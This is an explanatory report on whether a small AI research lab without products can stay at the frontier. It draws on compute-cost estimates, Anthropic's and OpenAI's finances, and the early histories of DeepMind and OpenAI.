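# Can a small research team without products stay at the frontier of AI?

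## What a leading AI model costs and what products pay for

ChatGPT, Claude and similar AI systems run on large models. A company produces such a model by feeding huge amounts of text and other data through specialized chips, which adjust the model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it is good at predicting, answering and carrying out tasks. Only a few companies build the strongest models, and most of them are big. They sell subscriptions to the public and model access to businesses, and they employ large engineering staffs to keep the service running.

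Product-free labs, which sell little or nothing and fund their research from investors, donors or an owner, have long existed alongside these companies. DeepMind started in London in 2010 with researchers and no product. OpenAI and Anthropic, which now take in billions of dollars a quarter, both spent their first years in much the same way. Since about 2024, investors have put very large sums into a new group of research-first companies, called neolabs, usually because of who founded them. These investors are betting that a few dozen or a few hundred excellent researchers with enough computing power can match companies many times their size, and might even do better without customers to look after.

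Whether the bet makes sense depends on what it takes to build a leading model, and on what "leading" means.

### Three meanings of the frontier

The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time and the few labs that build them. People disagree about which labs qualify partly because they apply different tests.

By one definition, a lab is at the frontier if its best model ranks it among the top five labs on a recognized index. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, publishes a widely used index that combines many separate tests. It resets the scale between versions, so only scores from the same version can be compared. Rank is easy to check, but the cutoff of five is somewhat arbitrary. A lab can fall out of the top five without its models getting worse, because rivals released better ones, and a lab that releases nothing has no rank.

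Another test is how many months ago the leader had a model as good as the lab's current one. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on the state of the industry that spring, estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about eight months. It argues that the gap is larger than the conventional estimate of three to six months because Chinese models do better on benchmarks than in real use, and that eight months is enough to make a product uncompetitive. A lab with no product avoids that harm. But Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, expects any ability that appears at the frontier to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. A lab eight months behind is therefore not far ahead of what anyone can download.

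The last test is invention, which a lab passes by being first with a method that the others then adopt. A lab can pass this test and fail the other two. According to Second Thoughts, Google invented the key technologies behind modern AI and was then caught off guard when OpenAI turned them into ChatGPT. A small lab could in principle come up with an important idea, publish it or let it leak, and never have a model in anyone's top five.

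The three tests also cost different amounts to meet, because a lab that follows can skip much of the work that a leading lab must pay for.

### Where the computing power goes

A leading lab's largest expense is compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialized chips. Some of it goes into the final training run, which produces the model the company releases. Some goes into experiments, which consist of small trial runs, tests of which ideas work, the generation of artificial training data, and whole models that the company trains but never releases. The rest goes into inference, running the finished model to answer users or do tasks.

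When a company or a journalist gives "the cost of training" a model, the figure nearly always covers the final run alone. The few million dollars that the Chinese lab DeepSeek gave as the training cost of its V3 model in 2024 is a figure of that sort. It leaves out the experiments that told the lab which run to do, and it leaves out serving the model afterwards. (Salaries are missing too.)

The gap is large. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), from Epoch AI, compares OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. For OpenAI, it uses an earlier Epoch estimate based on press reports. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. For each of them, the paper compares the disclosed spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the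 models the company released about three months later.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | fourth quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's spending on research compute went to something other than the models people could use. These estimates are very uncertain. The final-run share at MiniMax falls to about 12% without its video model Hailuo, whose training cost is very uncertain, and Z.ai's disclosed figure covers only what it paid outside suppliers. Final runs would also make up a larger share of the actual calculations than of the spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently, with chips sitting idle between trials and jobs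 failing. Even so, final runs came out as the smaller part of spending at all three companies, which are in two countries and one of which spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others.

A lab at the frontier has to pay for experiments to find out which of many plausible directions work at scale. A lab behind it can learn from papers, rumors and the leader's model, or train on that model's outputs, which is called distillation. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction. Its share is the highest, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign. Z.ai does not fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. With only three data points, the argument is plausible but unproven. If it holds, a small lab can stay some months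 behind for far less money than it would need to hold a top rank. To be first with a method, it would have to pay for the experiments, including those that fail.

Anthropic appears to spend more on training than on inference. Working from press reports, Epoch AI put the company's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on training, which it treats as all research compute, and $2.7 billion on inference. It deduced the inference figure from a reported 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue. Training and inference together made up about 70% of the company's total expenses of about $9.7 billion, leaving about 30% for staff and everything else. According to Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to research, and less than a third, by estimate, went to serving customers.

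A lab that had done all of Anthropic's research in those six months but sold nothing would have given up $16.3 billion in revenue and, by that estimate, saved less than $3 billion on inference.

### What the largest runs cost

Outsiders can estimate the cost of a final run if they know roughly how many calculations it took. The method Denain and Wu used comes down to one line:

cost = calculations ÷ (peak speed of one chip × share of that speed actually achieved × 3,600) × hourly rent of one chip

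The 3,600 converts seconds to hours, so the division gives chip-hours. They based the estimate on Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak of about 10^15 (a million billion) calculations per second. They assumed that a large run achieves 15% to 35% of that peak and that renting one chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

A training run of 10^26 calculations would take about 112 million chip-hours, since one chip at 25% of its peak speed does about 9 × 10^17 calculations an hour. At $2.25 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $250 million. The most favorable assumptions in the ranges lower that to $120 million, and the least favorable raise it to about $560 million. Because the estimate varies nearly fivefold even when the size of the run is known exactly, there is good reason to treat any single published cost with some suspicion.

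Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in total on the final training runs for all the models it released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, including GPT-4.5. The estimate excludes the "derisking runs" that prepared for them. In 2024, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expected higher spending, with the leading developers spending close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion within the next two years.

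Final training runs do not always grow from one model to the next. Epoch AI argued that GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5, probably because competition left OpenAI no time to scale up the later stages of training. Over the same period, OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. The cost of developing AI can therefore rise even when final runs shrink.

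Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, found that the compute in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. If it keeps growing at least fourfold a year, the largest models of 2030 will take about 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. The chips and buildings for such a run would cost around $200 billion. A company would use the same chips for years and for many purposes, so the report puts the cost attributable to a single model in the billions.

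There is less public evidence for 2026. Second Thoughts calls a cutting-edge model a multi-billion-dollar undertaking and counts only five companies that have been able to spend at that level. A crude extrapolation gives a similar figure. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If about half of that goes to research, as the 2025 figures suggest, and a tenth of the research spending goes to final training runs, OpenAI would spend about $2.5 billion on final runs for its released models that year. Both fractions could easily have changed since Epoch estimated them, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

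### The yearly bill and who pays it

For a lab that wants to stay at the frontier, the yearly compute bill matters more than the cost of any one training run. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or close to $40 billion at a yearly rate. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

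Costs have risen even faster in recent quarters. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025. The second quarter accounted for $5.6 billion of the 2026 total, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first.

Anthropic's revenue now exceeds its spending on compute. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in less than 70 cents of revenue per dollar of compute at the end of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, on revenue of $17 billion, the ratio fell to about $1.70. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching program and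 $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts.

The price difference matters a good deal for labs without revenue. Anthropic gets the cheaper rate by committing to pay for years ahead. Its compute and infrastructure commitments stood at about $895 billion in early November 2026, and Tully calculated that $441 billion (70%) of one $630 billion group of contracts is non-cancellable. A supplier presumably wants evidence that a tenant can pay before signing such a contract, and $17 billion in quarterly sales is good evidence. A lab that relies on its last funding round has a harder case to make and may pay more per chip than its rivals.

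OpenAI, by contrast, has costs well above its revenue. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), citing accounts that other outlets obtained, reports revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, almost three times the level of a year earlier. The adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, which implies costs of about $20.9 billion, of which customers covered 48%. The loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter, but it fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue.

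OpenAI's adjusted loss excludes pay in shares, which came to $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*. The $10.9 billion is an operating loss, which is not the same as the fall in OpenAI's cash balance. Comparisons with Anthropic also need care, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.

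Even allowing for the accounting, customers have paid for a larger share of Anthropic's spending than of OpenAI's. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has raised $141 billion over its life and still has $131 billion, so its customers have in effect paid for most of what it has done. OpenAI's customers pay for about half, and its investors are covering much of the rest. Those investors seem willing, since The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) that the company is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and putting off any stock-market listing until 2027.

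Like OpenAI, a lab without products depends on investors, but it has no revenue. It can still be viable because the sums involved can be much smaller. When asking investors for more money, OpenAI can show them sales that nearly tripled in a year, while a lab with no sales has to persuade them with its research results and the reputations of its staff.

### Rent against payroll

A calculation for one gigawatt of data center capacity gives a sense of how much of this cost talent could replace. The industry now measures its largest data centers in gigawatts of electrical power, and the leading labs rent capacity in blocks of about one gigawatt.

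An Nvidia H100, still a standard reference chip, draws 700 watts. The rest of the server, the networking and the cooling roughly double that, to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. One gigawatt therefore supports about 714,000 chips, which provide about 6.3 billion chip-hours in a year of round-the-clock use. At $2.25 an hour, the middle of the range that Denain and Wu used in March 2026, the rent is about $14 billion a year. Their full range gives $9 billion to $19 billion. The lower end now looks too low, because Second Thoughts reports that the rental price of even four-year-old H100s climbed sharply in the spring of 2026, when demand outran supply. For comparison, capefearadvisors notes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Anthropic rents capacity in two data-center clusters from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year.

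Labs do not publish what they pay individual researchers, so this estimate assumes a generous $10 million a year each. Fifty researchers would then cost $500 million a year, or one twenty-eighth of the data center's annual rent. At $50 million each, they would still cost less than a fifth of the rent. Payroll would equal the rent only at about $280 million per researcher per year.

Big companies bid so high for well-known researchers because chips cost far more than staff. When chip rent is $14 billion, making the chips even 1% more productive is worth $140 million, so an extra $10 million for a researcher who can do that is a bargain. For the same reason, a lab that keeps its staff to fifty reduces its total costs only slightly.

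A small lab can rent much less than a gigawatt. At the same price, $1 billion rents about 50,000 H100s for a year, or some 70 megawatts. The $1 billion is about seven times what MiniMax spent on research compute in the year that Denain and Wu examined, and one-fifth of what OpenAI spent in 2024. A well-funded neolab can therefore afford serious research that might produce a new method or keep it within months of the leaders, though matching their yearly spending would take much more money.

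### What products bring besides money

Besides revenue, products bring a lab user data. People who use a model show its maker what they want from it and where it fails, and some of this can become training data, though its value is hard to estimate. *AI in 2030* forecasts that good human-written text will grow scarce and that specialist data on valuable problems will grow more valuable, which favors companies whose customers bring them such problems. It also argues that labs can increasingly use compute to generate training data for reasoning, which would let a lab without users make up for the shortage by spending more on compute. Having users is also not enough to reach the frontier. Meta has billions of them, but in the spring of 2026 Second Thoughts judged that it had never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model.

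Less obviously, products also pay for engineers who know how to run systems at scale. Serving a model to millions of people is difficult even for a company that is good at it. Second Thoughts describes frequent outages at Anthropic in early 2026, and at least three occasions on which botched attempts to free up computing capacity made its coding tool, Claude Code, worse. One of those took more than a month to fix. Companies build up this skill because customers complain when it is missing, and some of it carries over to training. The share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves is in the denominator of the cost formula, so a team that raises it from 15% to 30% halves the cost of the run, which could save $250 million on a $500 million run.

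Such savings are also the best argument for small teams, because an unusually good group of fifty might find them without ever having served a customer. There is separate evidence on whether, and how far, skill can replace compute in this way.

Investors' money can stand in for revenue for a time, as it does for about half of OpenAI's costs. It can also buy some data and hire engineers away from the companies that trained them. The figures don't show whether a lab can do all of this at once, at the leaders' scale and for long enough, while using talent to make up for what money can't buy. Which of revenue, user data and experienced engineers can a small team replace with skill or investors' money, and which can it get only by selling something?

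## DeepMind: a research lab that sold itself to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and video game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he met Legg. He had been friends with Suleyman since his school days. The *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* from Companies House, Britain's company register, shows that the company was incorporated on 23 September 2010 as Friars 2022 Limited and renamed on 15 November.

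The founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do intellectual work at least as well as a person. Hassabis told a Stanford audience that he had pitched British venture capitalists a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, and that the plan confused people (McDowell, 2026).

Hassabis had more luck in California. The journalist Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine investigation based on 25 mostly anonymous sources, that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the Singularity Summit, a futurist conference. He wanted a minute with its funder, the billionaire Peter Thiel. DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Other backers included Elon Musk, the venture firm Horizons Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, whose fund joined in two later rounds.

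DeepMind also had a more ordinary business plan, which was to design games and spend the proceeds on research. It never had to test that plan. Hassabis had written *Theme Park*, which sold 15 million copies, at another studio, but he closed his own studio, Elixir, in 2005 after several of its games flopped.

DeepMind at first fit in the attic of a terraced house on Russell Square, and seven people wrote the paper that made its name. Hodson thinks its early hiring was perhaps its greatest accomplishment, since many recruits came from Europe, where the Silicon Valley giants were paying less attention. Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that he stayed in London because he knew the talent was there and expected to have the field to himself for four or five years.

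### Learning Atari games from the screen

DeepMind started with games because they are self-contained and the score can measure a learning program's progress. The first was Pong. The program kept losing 21–0 to the game's built-in opponent for what Hassabis remembers as six months, though he concedes it may have been two. The founders were taking no salary, and their couple of million dollars was running out. Hassabis began to think they might be 10 or 20 years too early. Then the program won a point, and before long it was winning whole games.

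*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, December 2013) describes a program called a Deep Q-Network, or DQN. It used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for success. Until then, researchers had applied this method mostly to toy problems.

The researchers gave the program only what a player sees on the screen, not the rules of the game or the positions of objects. The Atari 2600 console produces a color picture of 210 by 160 pixels. The researchers turned each picture gray, shrank it and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels. A single picture doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so they gave the network the last four together, a total of 28,224 numbers.

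The reward was the change in the game's score. Scores vary widely from game to game, so during training the researchers counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. This let them use the same learning settings for all the games, but the program couldn't distinguish large gains from small ones.

The network had three hidden layers. The first applied 16 small filters to patches of the picture, the second applied 32 filters to the first layer's output, and the third combined the results in 256 units. The output layer produced one number for each of the 4 to 18 moves a game allowed. Counting the connections gives about 680,000 parameters, while a modern language model has billions.

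Each output number, called Q, estimated the total reward the program could still collect if it made that move now and played as well as possible afterwards. Training pushed Q toward a target:

target = reward just received + γ × (highest Q among the next available moves)

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. After each step, training adjusted the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the target.

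The target depends on the network's own estimates, so errors can compound, and earlier researchers had found that this kind of learning could go badly wrong with neural networks. DeepMind addressed this with experience replay. The program kept its last million frames of play and trained on 32 randomly chosen moments at a time, which stopped long runs of nearly identical frames from dominating. To make the program explore, the researchers had it move at random at first, then lowered the share of random moves to 10% over the first million frames.

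They tested it on seven games, with the same network and settings each time. The one exception was that the program chose a move on every fourth frame, but on every third in Space Invaders, because the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible otherwise. These are the average scores:

| Game | Best earlier learning program | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
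| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q\*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the human expert, who had about two hours with each game, at Breakout, Enduro and Pong. The paper describes its play at Beam Rider as close to human, although the score is 55% of the expert's. At the last three games, which require plans over longer stretches, it managed between 6% and 16%. The paper's claim to a record on six of the seven games allows for a rival method that evolved its strategies and used a hand-built object detector, and whose best single game of Space Invaders was better than DQN's. (The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives six as the number of games played at human level, but the paper's own figure for that is three.)

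The skill was also brittle. Hodson notes that moving the Breakout paddle up even slightly would have made the program fail until it had trained again.

All this took very little compute. Mnih and colleagues report that 50,000 updates of the network took about 30 minutes, so one update for each of the 10 million training frames would take about 100 hours per game. Based on the network's size, one pass through it takes about 6 million calculations. Learning from one stored moment takes the equivalent of four passes, and each update uses 32 moments, so training on all seven games would have taken roughly 5 × 10^16 calculations.

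A run of 10^26 calculations, which now costs around $250 million, is about two billion times larger than the training for all seven games. An Nvidia H800 chip working at a quarter of its peak speed could do the arithmetic for all seven in under four minutes, for about 13 cents in rent. That leaves out the months of failed work on Pong, but a thousand experiments of the same size would add only about $130. In 2013, a rival would not have gained much of a lead by spending more on chips.

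### What Google paid and what it promised

Google confirmed in January 2014, a month after the paper appeared, that it was buying DeepMind. Reported prices range from $400 million to $650 million. Hodson puts the price at $600 million and the return for Thiel and the other early investors at 5,000%.

Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google despite a larger offer from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026). He told the magazine he knew he was in some ways underselling the company, but thought Google would speed up progress toward AGI, mostly because of its enormous computing power.

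DeepMind may not have needed to sell. By Hodson's account, it had plenty of cash when it sold, so the shortage during the Pong experiments was over. The sale added compute and an owner that didn't need the research to pay for itself soon. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, credits Google's cash with letting DeepMind's scientists do open-ended research without worrying as much about revenue.

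Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms. DeepMind would operate as a separate entity, and he insisted that it stay in London. The two sides also signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of any AGI that DeepMind might create. One of Hodson's sources said that all three founders sat on the board, but neither company published its membership.

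All three founders formally lost their board seats almost immediately, according to filings that Companies House received on 3 February 2014.

### A lab with one customer

DeepMind still had to file accounts in Britain after the sale, so outsiders can see what its research cost. Two Bloomberg articles cover the losses: *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* for 2017 and 2018, and *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* for 2019. TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) covers the first profit, and DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 has the latest figures.

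| Year | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54.4 million | −£302.2 million |
| 2018 | £102.8 million | −£470.2 million |
| 2019 | £265.5 million | −£476.6 million |
| 2020 | £826 million | +£44 million |
| 2023 | £1,527 million | +£113 million |
| 2024 | £1,325 million | +£174 million |

DeepMind lost about £1.25 billion from 2017 to 2019, and loans from its parent covered much of that. City A.M.'s *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts* reports that DeepMind owed £1.04 billion at the end of 2018, including £883 million to Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015. In 2019 Google waived £1.1 billion in loans and interest.

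DeepMind then became profitable within a year, even though its expenses rose from £717 million to £780 million, because its revenue tripled. That revenue came from its owner, Alphabet. Hodson found that DeepMind billed Alphabet companies £54 million in 2017, which matches its total revenue that year. The 2024 accounts define revenue as payment for research and development from other companies in the group.

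So DeepMind's profit depends on what Alphabet's companies charge one another. In 2024 its revenue fell by £202 million, but its profit rose because administrative costs fell by £277 million, mainly through smaller charges from other Alphabet companies. According to the same accounts, other parts of Alphabet employ all of DeepMind's staff, and the directors rely on Google's written assurance of financial support for at least the next 12 months.

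DeepMind's revenue and losses added together are a better measure of what its parent spent. They came to about £1.67 billion for 2017 to 2019. Staff alone cost £200 million in 2017, a hundred times what DeepMind raised from Thiel and the other first investors.

Some of the work was useful to Google. DeepMind said in 2016 that its software had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centers by up to 40%, but a Google employee told Hodson that DeepMind wanted publicity and something to show Alphabet.

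### AlphaGo and AlphaFold

DeepMind's most famous results came after the sale. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that combined reinforcement learning with other techniques, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in a five-game match in Seoul. Experts had predicted that this would take about another decade. Hassabis and David Silver, who led the project and had also worked on the Atari paper, had discussed it since their student days, so the idea predates Google's money by many years. Training was expensive because programs of this kind need the equivalent of thousands of years of human play, which DeepMind got through with what Hodson calls vast amounts of computer power.

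DeepMind next built AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, a problem biologists had worked on for 50 years. DeepMind trained it on about 150,000 known structures, used it to predict some 200 million, and gave the results away. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. Hassabis told Fortune that one benefit of being part of Google was having the resources and time for such problems. He has also praised Google's executives for agreeing to release something so valuable, which he doubts every company would have done.

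### Trying to get out

According to Axios, the founders Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion to make DeepMind independent again, and lawyers and bankers worked for three years to get Google to let it go. In the meantime, Google took over DeepMind's health division, which Suleyman led. DeepMind's partner hospitals got three days' notice of the change in November 2018.

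Google ended years of talks with DeepMind about autonomy in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spinout and a legal structure of the kind that nonprofit groups use among the options. Singh adds that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. If Hodson's source was right about the original board, this was a much weaker arrangement for the founders than the one from seven years earlier.

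Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. Hassabis told Fortune that even Google did not have enough compute for two frontier projects, so he put the people and the chips into one, the Gemini models. The combined unit, Google DeepMind, became responsible for the models inside Google's products, and Hassabis describes it as the company's engine room.

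In August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was the second author on the Atari paper and reports to Google's chief executive (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026).

### Could DeepMind have done it alone?

The Atari result is good evidence that a small group with no product can be first with an important method. DeepMind did it with a few million pounds, before Google owned it. But the experiments cost almost nothing, and hardly anyone else was trying. Hassabis joked at Stanford that DeepMind's early funding wouldn't pay for an intern today. Language model experiments are now expensive, and many groups are running them.

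The case is much weaker for the later results. DeepMind might have been able to turn down the sale and still reach AlphaGo a little later, using its own cash and money from willing investors. Paying for the whole lab would have been harder. Its 2019 expenses were about $980 million at the exchange rate Bloomberg used for the waived loan, so Hoffman's pledge would have covered roughly one year. After that, an independent DeepMind would have needed another billion dollars and would have had to look for customers, because its revenue came from the company it was trying to leave.

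Even with Google's money, DeepMind did not lead in every area of AI. It focused on games and proteins while OpenAI turned language models into ChatGPT. Hassabis says that probably the only scientific surprise for him in the past 15 years was how well transformers, the type of network behind these models, learned language. He now counts Google's products as an advantage, partly because their users give immediate feedback on new models.

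DeepMind's lack of customers is only a weak explanation for why it overlooked what customers would want, because Google had more customers than almost anyone and overlooked it too.

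## OpenAI and Anthropic before they had products

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015, almost two years after Google bought DeepMind. Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in startups, and Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX. They feared that Hassabis could end up with sole control of AGI and wanted a rival lab that would spread the benefits more widely.

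OpenAI's founders made it a nonprofit so that its researchers would not have to earn a return for anyone. It had no products or revenue, and a nonprofit can't sell shares, so it depended on donations from the start.

### A billion dollars pledged

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them in an email that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless." He suggested announcing $1 billion and offered to cover whatever other donors did not. OpenAI (2024) published the email in March, after Musk sued the company.

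Donors gave $137 million in cash, according to OpenAI, or less than 14% of the announced $1 billion. Amazon added $1.8 million in computing credits and discounts, and Microsoft and Google added at least $50 million each. This brought the total to about a quarter of the announced sum.

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million. According to *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026), an update from the trial of his lawsuit, he conceded on the stand that he had said he would commit up to $1 billion. He said he gave less because he had lost faith in the mission, and he argued that his reputation was also a contribution.

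Musk's share was larger in the early years. In November 2017, Brockman wrote in his journal that Musk had complained that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash. Some of the people named on OpenAI's website had given nothing. If nearly all of Musk's $38 million had arrived by then, OpenAI had received about $54 million in cash in its first two years.

### Why the founders decided they needed billions

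At first Sutskever, who led the research, thought money for chips mattered less than people. In February 2016 he wrote to Musk that powerful ideas come from top people and that large clusters of chips help but "play a less important role." OpenAI (2024) released this email along with others from the period.

By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind. He explained that university labs had once been able to compete with Google because a large cluster only let a lab run many small experiments at once, which he considered of little use. Then researchers learned to link hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train neural networks, and run a single experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time. Sutskever now attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. He estimated that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger.

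OpenAI had run into this while teaching a program to play the video game Dota 2. Each experiment on a simplified version, with one player on each side, used more than 1,000 processor cores. Experiments on the full game, with five players on each side, would need to be at least ten times larger.

In July Sutskever said that OpenAI had 55 staff and 600 GPUs, or about 11 each, and that he wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 and that DeepMind allotted 50 to each researcher for exploratory work alone. He thought several key ideas for AGI were still missing, so hardware alone wouldn't be enough, but he believed researchers would find those ideas if they could run the relevant experiments in 7 to 10 days. He compared researchers with slow computers to physicists whose particle accelerator is too small.

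The 5,000 GPUs would have cost at most $18 million to buy and run for a year, which OpenAI's donors could have managed. The problem was Sutskever's forecast that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year, to a total of less than $10 billion for AGI. This was a guess, and the same email contains some bad ones, including that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years. He was right that spending would grow, but his total was too low. OpenAI committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, about five times his estimate for the whole project.

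In August 2017 OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota, and Musk called the win "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. He and the other founders agreed that the next step should be a for-profit company, but not on who would run it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever told him in September that this would give him a path to absolute control over AGI. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

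He had given $5 million a quarter until that May. Reid Hoffman, who also pledged money to help DeepMind separate from Google, then covered salaries and operating costs.

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces a long excerpt from the November 2017 journal entry, in which Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018 and added that, right then, "more dollars wouldn't make us move faster." But he also expected OpenAI to need about $10 billion eventually. Musk told him that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw that figure. Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between, asked how a nonprofit was going to raise billions.

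OpenAI's leaders spent 2018 exploring ways to raise money. In January Brockman told Musk that wealthy people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. The founders considered raising $10 billion by selling a new digital currency, then dropped the idea. Musk, who had proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla with a $1 billion budget, left the board in February.

OpenAI aimed to raise $100 million in donations that year and got just under $50 million, according to *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026), another update from the trial. The donors included foundations set up by Hoffman and by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and a trading firm owned by cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The nonprofit listed $51 million in expenses for 2018 in its tax filings, according to Fortune (2026).

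Donations therefore came close to covering what OpenAI spent in 2018, and could probably have kept a lab of about that size going for years. In December Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. Nine days later Musk replied that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it." He estimated that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google without a dramatic change.

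OpenAI chose which emails to publish while it was fighting Musk in court. The selection probably matters little on the question of money, because the two sides agreed that OpenAI needed billions. Musk said so more bluntly than anyone else in the published emails. The two sides disputed whether Altman and Brockman had promised Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit.

The court never settled whether the founders' messages had created a formal charitable trust or whether Altman and Brockman had then violated it, which were among the issues in the case, according to Fortune (2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for two hours before finding that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims.

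### A company with capped profits

OpenAI's solution was OpenAI LP, a new kind of for-profit company that it announced in March 2019 (OpenAI, 2019). The company could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board controlled it and investors had no vote on how to run it. OpenAI also capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first ones, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit.

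The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla invested $50 million in OpenAI at a valuation of $1 billion, so his firm could have earned up to $5 billion. He told Fortune (2026) that this was twice as large as any initial investment he had made in 40 years. The whole first round was $100 million, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure*, so it raised almost three-quarters as much as the nonprofit ever collected in cash.

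The change also helped with hiring. Brockman had told Musk in early 2018 that OpenAI had the field's most talent-dense team but was losing people, almost always over pay. OpenAI could now give staff a stake in the company, as startups do.

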